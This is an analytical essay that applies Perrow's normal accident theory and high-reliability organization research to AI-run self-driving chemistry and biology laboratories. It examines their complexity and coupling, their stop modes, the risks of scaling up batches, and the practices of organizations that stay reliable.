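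The checks added about 0.03 seconds per command, or 1.5%. With the simulator, the delay was about 2 seconds, which more than doubled the time a command took. Most of that delay came from the simulator's graphical display, which the researchers plan to bypass.

One fault from these tests is closer to the interactions Perrow described. When a script sent one of the arms to a position it could not reach, the arm skipped the command without reporting an error. Suppose a script moves the arm from A to C by way of B, to avoid an object in between. If someone mistypes B as an unreachable position, the arm goes straight from A to C and hits the object. The typing error causes a collision only because the arm does not report it and an object is in the way.

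### Counting the possible pairs

A laboratory with *n* devices has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. The six devices on the Hein Lab's deck form 15 pairs. A seventh device could interact with each of those six, which would raise the number of pairs to 21.

At most 15 pairs of devices can interact, and the real number is probably lower. Only five pairs include the arm. The other ten consist of stationary devices, which can't collide and mostly affect one another through the vials that pass between them.

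The count also doesn't measure complexity in Perrow's sense, which depends on whether people expect an interaction and can see it. An assembly line with 100 stations has 4,950 pairs, but Perrow classed assembly lines as linear. Counting pairs misses interactions among three or more devices, too. One Hein Lab rule requires a container to hold both a solid and a liquid before it goes into the centrifuge, so the centrifuge depends on both the dosing machine and the pump.

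### Scoring the eight signs

Perrow's eight signs of complexity are a better guide than a count, though they rely on judgement. None of the papers about these laboratories uses them, so the scores that follow are a new application of his list. No single laboratory has published enough to be scored on all eight signs, so each score is based on the laboratory with the clearest evidence for that sign. This probably makes a typical laboratory look more complex than it is.

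The Hein Lab's deck shows two strong signs of interactive complexity. Its parts sit close together, and a single arm serves several devices, which is a common-mode connection. On the cheap copy, a file of shared coordinates was another common-mode connection, because one wrong number in it affected every command that used that location. However, people can see these connections in advance and plan for them. Walls enclose and separate the stations on one of the nearby Berlinguette Lab's platforms, but the stations all still depend on one central arm.

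Self-driving laboratories also score high on feedback loops, since each has one by definition. *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a loop can go wrong. An AI agent was looking for a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°, and the program recorded every failed test as 180°, the worst possible result. When the light behind the droplet shifted slightly, the image software could no longer trace the droplet's outline. Two measurements failed, and the 180° scores biased the planner's model against a promising range of mixtures. Earlier, an impossible recipe had received the same score, and the next eight suggestions were all far from that recipe.

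The shifted light would have spoiled only two measurements if the program had recorded them as missing. The agent did later work out that failures should count as missing data, and restarted the search from 18 valid measurements. An experimentalist found the problem with the light. The session lasted less than three hours, so the harm was small.

The same laboratory gives partial evidence of interconnected subsystems. Its messages travelled over shared channels without identification numbers, so the software might have matched a result to the wrong recipe. The team avoided this by running one experiment at a time. Shared scheduling can also connect subsystems. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Toronto, describes a central program that records which agent has claimed each device. If a claim lapses, the robot arm brakes to a stop. This is a sensible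 precaution, but a fault in the record-keeping could stop an arm while it is carrying a plate.

Self-driving laboratories also partly meet the criterion of having controls that affect one another. Most of RABIT's general rules make one part's permitted actions depend on the state of another. But there are only fifteen rules altogether, which an operator could learn, and the system is far simpler than the control room at Three Mile Island.

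Missing parts are easier to replace in these laboratories than missing expertise. Bai and colleagues' system designed, printed and installed a missing vial holder by itself. In contrast, one Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment to RABIT, and RABIT's developers spent another four hours correcting the entries, one of which had a minus sign in place of a plus. The researcher said they could not have managed without help.

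Indirect information is probably the most serious of the eight. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, gave AI agents control of a microscope that images atoms by moving a sharp metal tip over a surface. During one run, the motor that moves the tip over long distances jammed. The agent guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal, so it ordered longer moves. It later realized that the number of steps ordered did not show how far the tip had moved. The researchers then told it about the jam and raised the motor's voltage, but another 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres.

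Better sensors would help with this, but sensors can malfunction or raise false alarms, which is why the Berlinguette Lab stopped using its safety sensors. Mobile robots have the same weakness as the Hein Lab's gripper. Veeramani and colleagues note that a mobile robot may try to pick up a rack without detecting that a vial in it is out of place.

The microscope also scores strongly for limited understanding. An agent applied two identical voltage pulses to reshape the tip. The first left it with several points, and the second sharpened it. Nobody could have predicted either result, because the arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip is hidden. Chemists understand some parts of their equipment very well. Bai and colleagues' system predicted when liquid would arrive at points along a chemical reactor. In twelve tests with plain solvent and no reaction taking place, its predictions were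 off by less than 1.4 seconds on journeys of 5 to 10 minutes.

| Sign of complexity | Score | Clearest evidence | What would lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts close together | Strong | Hein Lab deck | Walls between stations |
| Common-mode connections | Strong | Hein Lab deck and its copy | Separate coordinate files; a second arm would help but could collide with the first |
| Interconnected subsystems | Partial | Droplet experiment | An identification number on every message |
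| Few substitutes | Partial | Hein Lab researcher | More people who can set up the equipment |
| Feedback loops | Strong | Droplet experiment | Recording failed measurements as missing |
| Controls that affect one another | Partial | RABIT's rules | Arms that report every skipped command |
| Indirect information | Strong | Jammed microscope motor | Sensors that measure movement directly |
| Limited understanding | Strong | Voltage pulses | Very little, while the laboratory studies the unknown |

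There is no rule for combining the signs of interactive complexity, so five strong scores don't prove that a laboratory is as complex as a nuclear plant. The last column supports Leveson's view that much complexity is a design choice. Limited understanding is the exception, because researchers who fully understood a laboratory's materials would have little reason to experiment on them.

### Earlier uses of Perrow's theory for AI

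Researchers applied normal accident theory to AI before language models ran laboratories. Maas wrote about regulating "normal AI accidents" in 2018, and Chan published a workshop paper on the subject in 2021. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) cites Maas on the risk that competition will lead companies to neglect testing, and Chan on systems that perform badly when real data differs from the data they were built on. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argued that giving AI a broader role would make systems harder to understand and normal accidents more common.

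Bianchi and colleagues thought AI was already complex but that models were "not tightly coupled", because few systems connected one model to another, though they expected this to change. They cited the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as evidence of complexity. Size is weak evidence, for much the same reason that the pair count is. Their comparison with older translation software is better. Engineers could check each separate stage of that software, while a single large model has no such checkpoints.

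Connecting models has since become much more common. In Müller and colleagues' system, one agent interprets the scientist's goal and another writes the program for the experiments. For computer studies of molecules, these agents can also call on a third, which runs separately and builds the structures. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) examine behaviour that arises between agents and cannot be deduced from any one of them. They say research on the resulting risks is only beginning. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on Leveson and Perrow to extend to AI the idea that accidents can happen without a failed part.

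### What an AI planner adds

A conventional Bayesian planner chooses values within a range that people have set, so engineers know roughly what commands to expect. A language model can write a new procedure each time, often a poor one. *LabApprentice* (2026) cites a test in which experts judged only 24.9% of 607 protocols from AI agents to be executable in an automated chemistry laboratory. Most of the bad protocols would probably fail harmlessly, but safety rules have to cover a much wider variety of mistakes than they would for a Bayesian planner.

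People may also misunderstand why the planner chose an experiment. Müller and colleagues cite a study in which researchers randomly shuffled the experimental results given to an agent. Its performance hardly changed, which suggests that it relied on what it had learned in training rather than on the results. An operator who assumed that the agent was responding to the latest data would have been wrong. In another study they cite, a language model running a catalyst search made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

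Measurements don't solve this problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can follow a correct protocol, get a real measurement, and still give it an unsupported explanation. If the next experiment depends on that explanation, the error enters the feedback loop even though every instrument worked.

On the other hand, an AI agent can investigate odd results, which a simple optimizer can't do. When a flow-chemistry experiment by Müller and colleagues gave a yield of exactly zero, the operator asked the agent to look into it. The agent retrieved the raw spectrum, checked that the instrument had run the intended scan, and found no product signal, so the zero appeared to be genuine. An AI planner can therefore help people work out what has happened, even though it also adds unexpected behaviour to a laboratory.

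### A laboratory that builds itself

*Self-Building Labs*, published in October 2026, describes a system that changes the laboratory's setup as well as the experiment. A scientist gives the system a goal, photographs of the room and a description of the equipment. AI agents then work out what is missing, build a digital twin and develop the robot movements, software connections and workflows that the experiment needs. The system can also propose a new layout for the room.

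In the main physical demonstration, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. It prepared 96 small samples by sending 236 commands to a liquid-handling robot. An arm then moved the plate through 19 stages of transfer, sealing and loading, and an instrument heated and measured it for eight hours. A person supplied the starting information and approved the plan. The system designed the layout only in simulation, where it compared 10,000 combinations of equipment position and robot grip for a sealed glovebox. Coordination between several workstations was also simulated.

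This kind of laboratory is a harder case for Perrow's theory than a chemical plant. Plant operators can spend years learning how the parts are connected, but the laboratory's connections may change with each new goal, and no person has designed them in detail. Bai and colleagues report some signs of complexity. Certain devices failed without producing an error, so the agent couldn't tell failure from success. Agents also disagreed and kept repeating the exchange until a person stepped in. They worked too fast for people to inspect everything they did. The digital twin can check for collisions between the shapes it contains, but chemical hazards need separate checks.

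Much of this complexity arises during development. Once a procedure works reliably, the system saves it as a script with fixed actions and sensor checks, which runs without the language model unless something unexpected happens. The researchers did this mainly because the agents were too slow for chemistry, but it also makes routine work more predictable. Before the quantum-dot run, the system locked the reviewed liquid-handling program so the equipment would reject any altered version.

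### Could automation make a laboratory easier to understand?

An automated laboratory could be easier to understand than one run by people if it is made of separate modules with clear connections and logs every command. Much of the skill in a laboratory run by people is tacit, and nobody records every movement at the bench, so if a reaction works one day and fails the next, the chemist may never learn what was different.

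Some of the tools for this exist. Müller and colleagues' software stores the predicted result, uncertainty and score that led the optimizer to suggest each experiment. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes records that match each line of code to video of the robot and to each sample well's history. Few laboratories run by people could reconstruct an experiment so precisely.

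The part of the argument about modularity is weaker. *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (2025) finds that chemistry workflows are often not modular because they run as fixed sequences of pre-programmed tasks. Even well-separated modules may share a robot arm, a network or a coordinate file.

Logs also help most after the event, while Perrow's theory concerns what operators can understand during it. The alarm printout at Three Mile Island ran late, so it was little use to the operators. A log also contains only what the equipment reports. The microscope's log would show 6,000 steps, but people had to compare images of the surface to learn that the tip had barely moved.

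Self-driving laboratories seem interactively complex, though less so than a nuclear plant. Most of the RABIT bugs would count as component failures in Perrow's terms, since one wrong line led to a collision that any designer could foresee. The skipped command and the shifted light are better examples of small faults combining unexpectedly. Wattoo and colleagues could explain the skipped command, and an experimentalist traced the cause of the shifted light, but neither had to do so while a dangerous reaction was running out of control.

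## Are self-driving laboratories tightly coupled, and how much harm could follow?

How well Perrow's theory applies to self-driving laboratories also depends on how tightly coupled they are, because a confusing fault does little damage if people have enough time to work it out. The most useful test is whether a laboratory can stop in a safe state. Often the same laboratory has some steps that can easily stop safely and others that can't.

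### The A-Lab at night

The A-Lab at Berkeley weighs and mixes powders, heats them in furnaces, grinds the product and examines it with X-rays, often overnight with nobody there. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the work halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and that the robots can't always restart by themselves. A graduate student, who may be asleep, gets an email and a Slack message, and can then log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

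The laboratory's orchestrator makes these halts fairly easy to tolerate. In *AlabOS*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2024) explain that each task must reserve its equipment and a place for every sample before it starts. Tasks wait in a queue until both are available. Most operations take minutes to hours, so a short wait makes little difference. If someone cancels a running task, its program determines how to halt without suddenly interrupting the robots. When a fault needs a person, the software sends a notice with a list of possible actions and waits for a reply.

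The error rates Fei and colleagues give for each kind of task imply that about 277 of 8,888 tasks hit an error, and that about 84 of those failed completely. That is an error about every other day over roughly a year and a half of operation. Most of these errors were probably harmless, because a powder at room temperature can sit in its container until morning. A sample stuck in a hot furnace may bake too long, but this mainly spoils the sample.

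Heating under a controlled flow of gas had the highest error rate, with errors in 6 of 27 tasks, though the sample is small. A stoppage during this step could also be awkward, because the gas may have to keep flowing while the furnace is hot.

### Scoring the six signs of coupling

Fei and colleagues don't use Perrow's six signs of tight coupling, so the scores below, like the complexity scores, are a new application of his list. The table compares the A-Lab's powder handling with the general case of a heat-producing reaction that has lost its cooling.

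| Sign of tight coupling | A-Lab handling powders | Reaction without cooling |
|---|---|---|
| No room for delay | Weak: samples can wait in a queue | Strong: the temperature keeps rising |
| Fixed order of steps | Partial: heating comes before measurement, but different samples can go in any order | Strong: nothing else helps until the heat is under control |
| Only one way to reach the goal | Weak: the laboratory can use another furnace or remake the sample | Partial: operators may be able to restore cooling or add something that stops the reaction |
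| Little slack | Partial: there are 289 places for samples and four box furnaces, but only one X-ray instrument | Strong: the only slack is the gap between the working temperature and a dangerous one |
| Buffers only where designers put them | Strong: robots can use only the places that operators have defined | Strong: a relief valve or spare coolant has to be there already |
| Substitutes only where designers planned them | Partial: a person can take over by day, but not from bed | Strong: nobody can improvise a cooler in a few minutes |

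The A-Lab's one strong score comes from automation. A chemist who finds a shelf full can put the tray on any clear bench, but a robot needs a position already in the database. Shared equipment can also create a deadlock. The X-ray instrument can't take a new sample until a robot removes the old one, so Fei and colleagues recommend giving unloading priority.

The two columns differ so much that it would be misleading to give a laboratory that does both kinds of work a single position on Perrow's chart. Each step has its own degree of coupling, and a laboratory can go from loosely to tightly coupled when a robot adds the last reagent.

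### When stopping is dangerous

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, describes the three types of stop in an international machinery standard. A machine can cut its power immediately, halt under control and then cut its power, or halt under control and keep its power on. Cutting the power may make a robot arm drop what it is holding, so an arm carrying an open flask may need to stay powered.

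RABIT, the Hein Lab's command checker, stops the experiment when a command breaks a rule. Wattoo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping can be dangerous if the arm is left holding a volatile substance, because someone could bump into the arm. They suggest that a fail-safe routine may be better in such cases. For example, the arm could put the vial down in a ventilated enclosure before it stops.

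Emergency stops have a different purpose from pauses. Agilent's *Emergency stops*, a manual page for a robot that handles sample plates, warns that the arm may keep moving from momentum after someone presses the button, and that the run may be impossible to resume. Agilent recommends a main button that stops the robot and every other device on the same safety circuit. This is good protection for someone whose hand is in the way, but if a coolant pump were on that circuit, stopping it could cause a worse emergency.

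Several kinds of experiment have a safe state only while something keeps running:

- A heat-producing reaction needs cooling, and usually stirring, until the reactive material is used up.
- Air-sensitive materials need an unbroken seal or a supply of inert gas. Zhu and colleagues describe the Schlenkputer, a system that automates this kind of chemistry with customized glassware.
- In continuous flow, pumps push chemicals through a narrow reactor. If the pumps stop, the mixture inside stays under heat or light for longer than planned.
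- Living cultures keep growing and using up nutrients, and they may die if a robot stops while they are outside the incubator.

For these experiments, a good stop command would halt the robots and the supply of new reagents but leave the cooling, gas or incubator on. Engineers have to decide what stays on for each process, because a stop that is safe for a powder could ruin a cell culture or overheat a reactor.

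Continuous flow is less tightly coupled than it sounds. Möller and colleagues used the AI agent from the droplet experiment to direct a flow-chemistry platform called RoboChem-Flex for 128 hours. The platform was busy for 34 of those hours and idle for the rest, mostly at night and during a long stop to prepare hardware. It accepted only one campaign at a time, and a technician had to certify the layout of the vials before any chemistry began. If a run failed before the analysis, the agent either retried it or paused the campaign. The platform could therefore wait between runs, though not necessarily during one. Light drove this reaction, so switching off the lamp should have stopped most of it.

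### Time to harm and time to respond

Coupling can also be expressed as a comparison of two times. Let *H* be the time from a disturbance until it causes harm, and *R* the time people need to respond:

*R* = time to notice + time to understand + time to act

People can prevent the harm only if *R* is less than *H*. Suppose a remote operator needs 15 minutes: five to see the alert, five to work out the problem from the cameras and five to act.

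If a rack of powders jams and the powders would absorb too much moisture after eight hours, *H* is 480 minutes and the margin is 465 minutes. The operator could take another seven and a half hours to respond without losing the samples.

If a reaction loses its cooling and warms by 5 °C per minute, and the danger begins 30 °C above the normal temperature, perhaps because the solvent boils, *H* is six minutes. The remote operator would be nine minutes too late, while a chemist at the bench who needed two minutes would have four to spare. The same reaction is therefore tightly coupled for the remote operator but not for the chemist.

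These times are realistic for an industrial accident. In 2007 a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a chemical company in Jacksonville, Florida, about ten minutes after operators reported a cooling problem, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). An operator who needed 15 minutes would have been about five minutes too late.

A quick alert helps little if people need more time to understand it than they have. The people at T2 were already on site, but they didn't understand the danger. The process had a second, unwanted reaction that began above 390 °F (about 199 °C), slightly hotter than normal production. The CSB found that the company had not recognized this hazard, despite making 174 earlier batches and having some near misses.

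Accidents can also go unnoticed for a long time, because mobile robots can miss the spills and dropped vials that Veeramani and colleagues describe. If a robot misses a vial of solvent that breaks at ten in the evening and nobody comes in until eight the next morning, the spill goes unnoticed for ten hours, and the 15-minute estimate is irrelevant.

Automatic controls can respond much faster than people. A temperature sensor that shuts off the reagent and opens a cooling valve might need only a few seconds. *Physical AI* recommends that a robot have a safe way to wait whenever help might take longer than the remaining safety margin. In Perrow's terms, both are buffers that designers have added. They work well against loss of cooling, which is easy to foresee, but in a system accident an automatic response may quickly do the wrong thing.

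### What a larger batch changes

Suppose a mixture releases 100 joules per gram as it reacts, and warming one gram of it by 1 °C takes 2 joules. If no heat escapes, the temperature rises by

Δ*T* = 100 / 2 = 50 °C

The mass cancels out, so a gram and a kilogram both warm by 50 °C, but the kilogram releases 100,000 joules and the gram only 100. The larger batch also cools more slowly. If the shape stays the same, a batch with 1,000 times the volume is 10 times as wide and has 100 times the surface area, so each gram has a tenth as much surface through which to lose heat.

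To see how much this matters, suppose the reaction releases its heat evenly over ten minutes, which would warm the mixture by 5 °C per minute if none escaped. With ordinary heat loss to the room, the temperature rise after *t* minutes is

Δ*T* = 5τ(1 − e^(−*t*/τ))

where τ is the time the batch would take to lose about 63% of its extra heat if the reaction stopped. If τ is five minutes for a gram, it is about 50 minutes for a kilogram and half a minute for a milligram.

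| Batch | Total heat released | τ | Highest temperature rise | Time to reach 30 °C above normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 milligram | 0.1 J | 0.5 minutes | 2.5 °C | Never |
| 1 gram | 100 J | 5 minutes | 22 °C | Never |
| 1 kilogram | 100,000 J | 50 minutes | 45 °C | 6.4 minutes |

The recipe is the same in every row. A milligram or a gram stays safe without intervention, but the kilogram passes the danger point long before a remote operator could respond. A real kilogram would probably pass it even sooner, since the reaction would speed up.

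A small self-driving laboratory could therefore pass a risk on to others. A planner that works with milligrams could recommend a high-yielding recipe without any sign that it produces much heat, because such small samples barely warm up. The danger would appear only in a larger batch. *Safe(r) self-driving labs #1*, a 2026 post by a writer with laboratory experience, lists scaling up among the risks that need checking before these systems move beyond their test environment. Measuring the heat each promising recipe releases would be a sensible condition for scaling it up.

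Adding a reagent slowly can make even a large reaction easier to stop because, as *Safe-SDL* explains, it limits how much unreacted material is present at any moment. If only a tenth of the reagent is waiting to react when the cooling fails, and the equipment stops adding more, the mixture in the example can warm by only about 5 °C more. *Safe-SDL* also recommends designing some processes so that the materials stay within their limits even if cooling fails completely. Both measures give the laboratory a safe state that doesn't depend on anyone intervening.

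### Does automation tighten the coupling?

Perrow put research firms in the loosely coupled half of his chart and chemical plants in the tightly coupled half. Automation could plausibly move research towards tight coupling. Zhu and colleagues note that when chemists go home, experiments pause and half-finished materials wait. They count this as lost time, but Perrow would call it slack. He says in his encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, that tight coupling may be necessary for the most economical operation and the highest speed. Sisson reports that the A-Lab already repeats its cycle at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher.

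Keeping expensive equipment busy also uses up slack. Suppose a laboratory normally uses a fraction *u* of its capacity and then loses eight hours to a jam. Work keeps arriving, so the time it needs to clear the backlog is

8*u* / (1 − *u*) hours

The laboratory catches up in 8 hours when it runs at half capacity, but takes 72 hours at 90%. At 90%, a second jam would probably happen before the laboratory had caught up from the first, given how often the A-Lab has errors.

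Still, the result in this example is a queue of late samples, which are seldom dangerous. The idle hours on RoboChem-Flex also show that an automated laboratory can have plenty of slack. The software can enforce pauses more reliably than a tired student can, for instance by refusing to start a hazardous step at night.

Automation has a greater effect on response time. *Safe(r) self-driving labs #1* warns that these laboratories may be able to act faster than a person can intervene. That is a reasonable concern about robots and planners, but a flask that overheats in six minutes does so whether a robot or a student filled it. The student, however, would be standing beside it. Removing the student can raise *R* from two minutes to 15, which makes a loosely coupled step tightly coupled.

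Automation therefore tightens coupling when hazardous reactions run unattended, unless an automatic control does what a chemist watching the reaction would have done. It mostly does not tighten coupling in moving, storing and measuring stable samples, which is a large part of what current self-driving laboratories do.

### How much harm could a laboratory do?

Tight coupling determines whether people can stop an accident, but the amount of harm also depends on what is in the room and, as at Bhopal, on who is nearby and whether they are warned. In his encyclopedia entry, Perrow compares the Vaiont dam in Italy, which failed without warning and killed 3,000 people, with the Grand Teton dam in the United States, where a few hours' warning kept the deaths to a few.

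Chemistry with milligrams or a few grams has low catastrophic potential, meaning that the harm would usually stay within the room even if every safeguard failed. Wattoo and colleagues ranked the 16 bugs in their test by severity, and their most serious category was breaking expensive equipment. That ranking understates the danger to people, partly because RABIT does not yet account for anyone nearby. Even a small amount of a very toxic or explosive product could seriously injure someone, though a few milligrams in a vial probably could not threaten a neighbourhood.

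A small experiment is more likely to cause a large loss through a fire that reaches other materials. A gram of the mixture in the earlier example releases 100 joules, while burning a litre of ethanol releases more than 20 million. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues warn that fires could be more severe near battery-powered mobile robots. The size of the vial is therefore a poor guide to the worst case if solvent bottles and charging robots are beside it. A safety review should cover how much material a single fire could reach. Storing solvents elsewhere may reduce the potential harm more than adding another camera would.

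Larger reactors can do more harm. T2's reactor held 2,500 gallons, according to ISHN's *Owners engineering educational gap contributed to 2007 fatal explosion and fire*. That is about 9,500 litres, or nearly a million 10-millilitre vials. A reactor of the same size exploded in November 2024 at a caramel-colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky. Both explosions were fatal. CSB's *Givaudan Second Investigation Update* (2025) lists ingredients that few people would expect to explode: sugar, phosphoric acid, sodium hydroxide, water and an additive to prevent foaming.

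The Louisville accident also shows a limit of passive safeguards. Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board finds runaway reaction caused Louisville reactor explosion* reports that the pressure built up faster than the relief system could handle. Relief valves and bursting discs need no software, but engineers have to know how violent the worst reaction could be to size them, which is difficult when a planner keeps choosing new mixtures.

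None of the self-driving laboratories described so far works at close to this scale. A laboratory with kilogram reactors would fall somewhere in between, since an accident there could kill people in the room and perhaps damage the building. If it ran heat-producing reactions unattended, it would belong with the chemical plants on Perrow's chart, and comparing it with the A-Lab would give little reason to think it safe.

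Biological work needs a separate judgement because the starting quantity doesn't limit the harm. A microbe that divides every half hour can produce about a million descendants in ten hours. Perrow placed DNA research near nuclear plants on his chart, and his encyclopedia entry later named genetic engineering as a possible addition to the list of risky systems. These judgements are too broad to apply to all biological automation. A laboratory that tests purified enzymes or harmless strains could do very little damage outside its walls, but one that handled a pathogen able to spread between people could, in the worst case, do more harm than any reactor.

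Stopping the robots would not stop a pathogen that had already escaped. It could also take days to notice the escape, because the first sign might be an illness, and by then other people might have caught it. Prevention therefore has to depend on containment and on which organisms a laboratory accepts.

*Safe-SDL* describes three layers of containment for automated biology. Physical barriers include air filters, ultraviolet sterilization and pressure differences that keep air flowing towards the contaminated area. Procedures require the robots to decontaminate themselves between operations, and monitors suspend the work when they detect contamination. Simply shutting the laboratory down can still be unsafe, because the pressure differences are usually maintained by fans that need power.

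The equipment's data may also lack important facts. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* points out that the danger of running a centrifuge depends on whether the rotor is sealed, what it contains and the laboratory's biosafety arrangements. The device's software interface typically reports none of these. The same command could be harmless with one sample and expose people to a pathogen with another, so limiting speed or running time would not be enough to keep them safe.

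## Can a laboratory that explores the unknown be a high-reliability organization?

Under Roberts's definition, a high-reliability organization has had tens of thousands of chances to fail catastrophically and has not done so. A self-driving laboratory that handles milligrams can't qualify, because it has few such chances. One that ran 30 hazardous reactions a day would reach 30,000 in under three years, but these laboratories are too new to have such a record. For now, it is more useful to ask whether a laboratory can work the way those organizations do.

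There are good reasons to think a laboratory that explores the unknown can be a high-reliability organization. Unlike an aircraft carrier's crew, a laboratory that works with small amounts can learn by trial and error. Most of its errors waste only a vial and some robot time, so it gets plenty of practice at explaining failures. Its equipment also records commands and readings automatically, so small errors leave more of a trace than they did on the carriers. Staff turnover doesn't rule out high reliability either, since carriers achieve it while replacing almost their whole crew in less time than a typical American doctorate takes.

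### The five processes at work

Weick and his co-authors described their five processes in terms of what people do. Applying them to self-driving laboratories, as this section does, is mostly new.

Preoccupation with failure would require someone to review every halt and every unexplained result. UC Santa Barbara's *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting* counts equipment failures and unexpected chemical reactions as near misses. By that standard, the A-Lab, with roughly 277 task errors in a year and a half, had about 15 near misses a month. If each review took half an hour, one person could review a month's near misses in about a day. Staff could then look for common causes at a regular meeting, but published accounts of these laboratories rarely describe such meetings.

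Halts are also the easiest failures to review, because someone notices them. *AEGIS* (2026), which presents software for checking liquid-handling robots, warns that a run can fail without an error message and leave corrupted data that compounds as the planner learns from it. A protocol may be valid code but make no sense as an experiment, or the robot may make a physical mistake that its log doesn't record.

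A month without anomalies could therefore mean that the checks are missing them. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, writes in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019) that high-reliability organizations treat an absence of anomalies as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. A laboratory could test its checks by planting faults and counting how many they catch. Wattoo and colleagues did this once with their 16 deliberate bugs, but to test new software, not as a routine.

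Reluctance to simplify is most important when an experiment yields nothing. According to *AI for Science in Space* (2026), a laboratory has to distinguish a valid experiment that didn't make the material from an invalid measurement and from an equipment failure. A planner that records all three as a low score will learn something false from the last two. The A-Lab made 41 of its 58 target materials in its best-known campaign. People later reground samples and heated them at a higher temperature, which produced two more. At least two of the 17 failures were therefore due to the procedure and didn't show that the material was impossible to make.

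Möller and colleagues document a simple safeguard of this kind. Their agent ran a program that would halt the flow-chemistry campaign after five results in a row with no yield or no detectable product, since such a streak suggests a broken instrument. Only two of the agent's 23 experiments had zero yield. At that rate, the chance of five in a row anywhere in the campaign is less than one in ten thousand, so a streak would be strong evidence of a fault. But an earlier, human-directed campaign on the same platform had 27 zero yields in 50 experiments. If those had fallen at random, the campaign would on average have contained about one streak of five with nothing broken, so somebody has to check that a rule like this suits the chemistry.

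Sensitivity to operations requires at least one person to have an up-to-date picture of the whole laboratory. Medical Laboratory Observer's *High reliability safety in the laboratory* advises managers of conventional laboratories to leave their offices and watch the work. At night in a self-driving laboratory, that person sees only what the software sends. During the flow-chemistry campaign, the monitoring program passed on alerts, changes of state and periodic signals that it was still running, and saved the full instrument record to disk.

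Such a filter works well for events that its designers thought to flag. It is less suited to gradual changes such as instrument drift and ageing reagents, which *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) lists among the things that can quickly worsen a planner's decisions. The dozen people who listen to a carrier landing hear everything and pick out what sounds odd, whereas the filter removes most of the information before it reaches anyone.

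Wu and colleagues have built an interface that supports commitment to resilience by letting a person take over a stalled robot remotely. They present it as a demonstration that this could be feasible, so it is some way from routine use. People would also need to practise responding to failures. A laboratory could rehearse a loss of cooling at two in the morning with whoever is on call, much as carrier crews rehearse emergencies on the bridge. AI agents need practice with failures too. *LabRobFail* (2026) finds that they learn largely from successful runs and see too few laboratory anomalies, and it offers a simulator and a large set of robot failures to help correct this.

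Deference to expertise would let a technician stop a campaign that the planner would otherwise continue. Two laboratories document part of this: in one, a technician makes a check before the flow-chemistry campaign, and in the other, a researcher can stop Liu and colleagues' agent. Neither arrangement is as broad as the one on a flight deck, where every sailor has the right to stop work. A professor who needs the results might resent a technician who stops the campaign.

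### Students, turnover and pressure for results

The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) examined how authority works in American academic chemistry. It followed serious accidents at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2008 and at Texas Tech University in 2010, where investigators found problems with preparation, training and adherence to safety rules. Karlene Roberts of the Berkeley group sat on the committee that wrote it.

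The committee found that professors run their laboratories very independently, and that some see inspections as violating their academic freedom. Students and junior researchers depend on their professor for funding and education, so they may be reluctant to raise a concern. People still regarded working late into the night as a rite of passage. Flight deck crews have almost the opposite attitude to junior people who speak up.

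Among other things, the committee recommended that laboratories report near misses without punishing anyone, and that universities consider safety when deciding on promotion and pay. APLU, an association of American public universities, includes the reporting recommendation in its guidance. But later evidence suggests that practice has lagged behind. *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, a 2022 article from AIChE, a society of chemical engineers, cites a survey in which 25% to 38% of people involved in an accident or injury had not told the professor in charge.

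Automation should help with some of this, because a robot logs its errors regardless of who is in charge or whose career they might hurt. But the log covers only the machine's part in an error. It might show that an arm hit the platform, but not that a tired student had changed a coordinate and was afraid to say so.

Leveson and colleagues point out that the original high-reliability organizations also had technology that changed slowly and that they understood almost completely. Research groups constantly rebuild their equipment, and the people who understand it leave. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, increasing turnover has made laboratory safety programmes more important.

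Turnover does more damage in a small research group than on an aircraft carrier, which has many people who can teach a newcomer the job. A research group may have one graduate student and some notes. Suppose each person has a 25% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. If two people understand the orchestrator, the chance that both leave in the same year is about 6%. If ten people understand it, the chance that all of them leave is about one in a million.

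These obstacles are serious, but they come from how universities organize research and would exist without robots. A company or a shared facility with permanent technicians could avoid many of them. A university could avoid some too, for instance by employing a technician who doesn't report to the professor and has the right to stop any run.

### When accepted knowledge is wrong

Better organization may not help if the hazard is a reaction that nobody has seen before. The nearest match in the accident literature comes from aviation. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an eighteen-foot section of its roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant died. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) argues that existing accident theories don't explain what happened.

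Boeing's engineers divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels, with straps around each one to stop a tear from spreading. They expected a rupture to open a single panel like a flap, but as a margin they allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. They also believed that cracks from metal fatigue grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time.

Tests supported these beliefs. When engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section, the skin flapped open safely. They also pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many times as they had designed it to withstand, and no major cracks appeared.

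The test fuselage was new, properly glued and dry, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew in warm, salty air. Flaws in the glue between its metal sheets had let in salt water, and the resulting corrosion put stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around many rivets in a row, then suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches.

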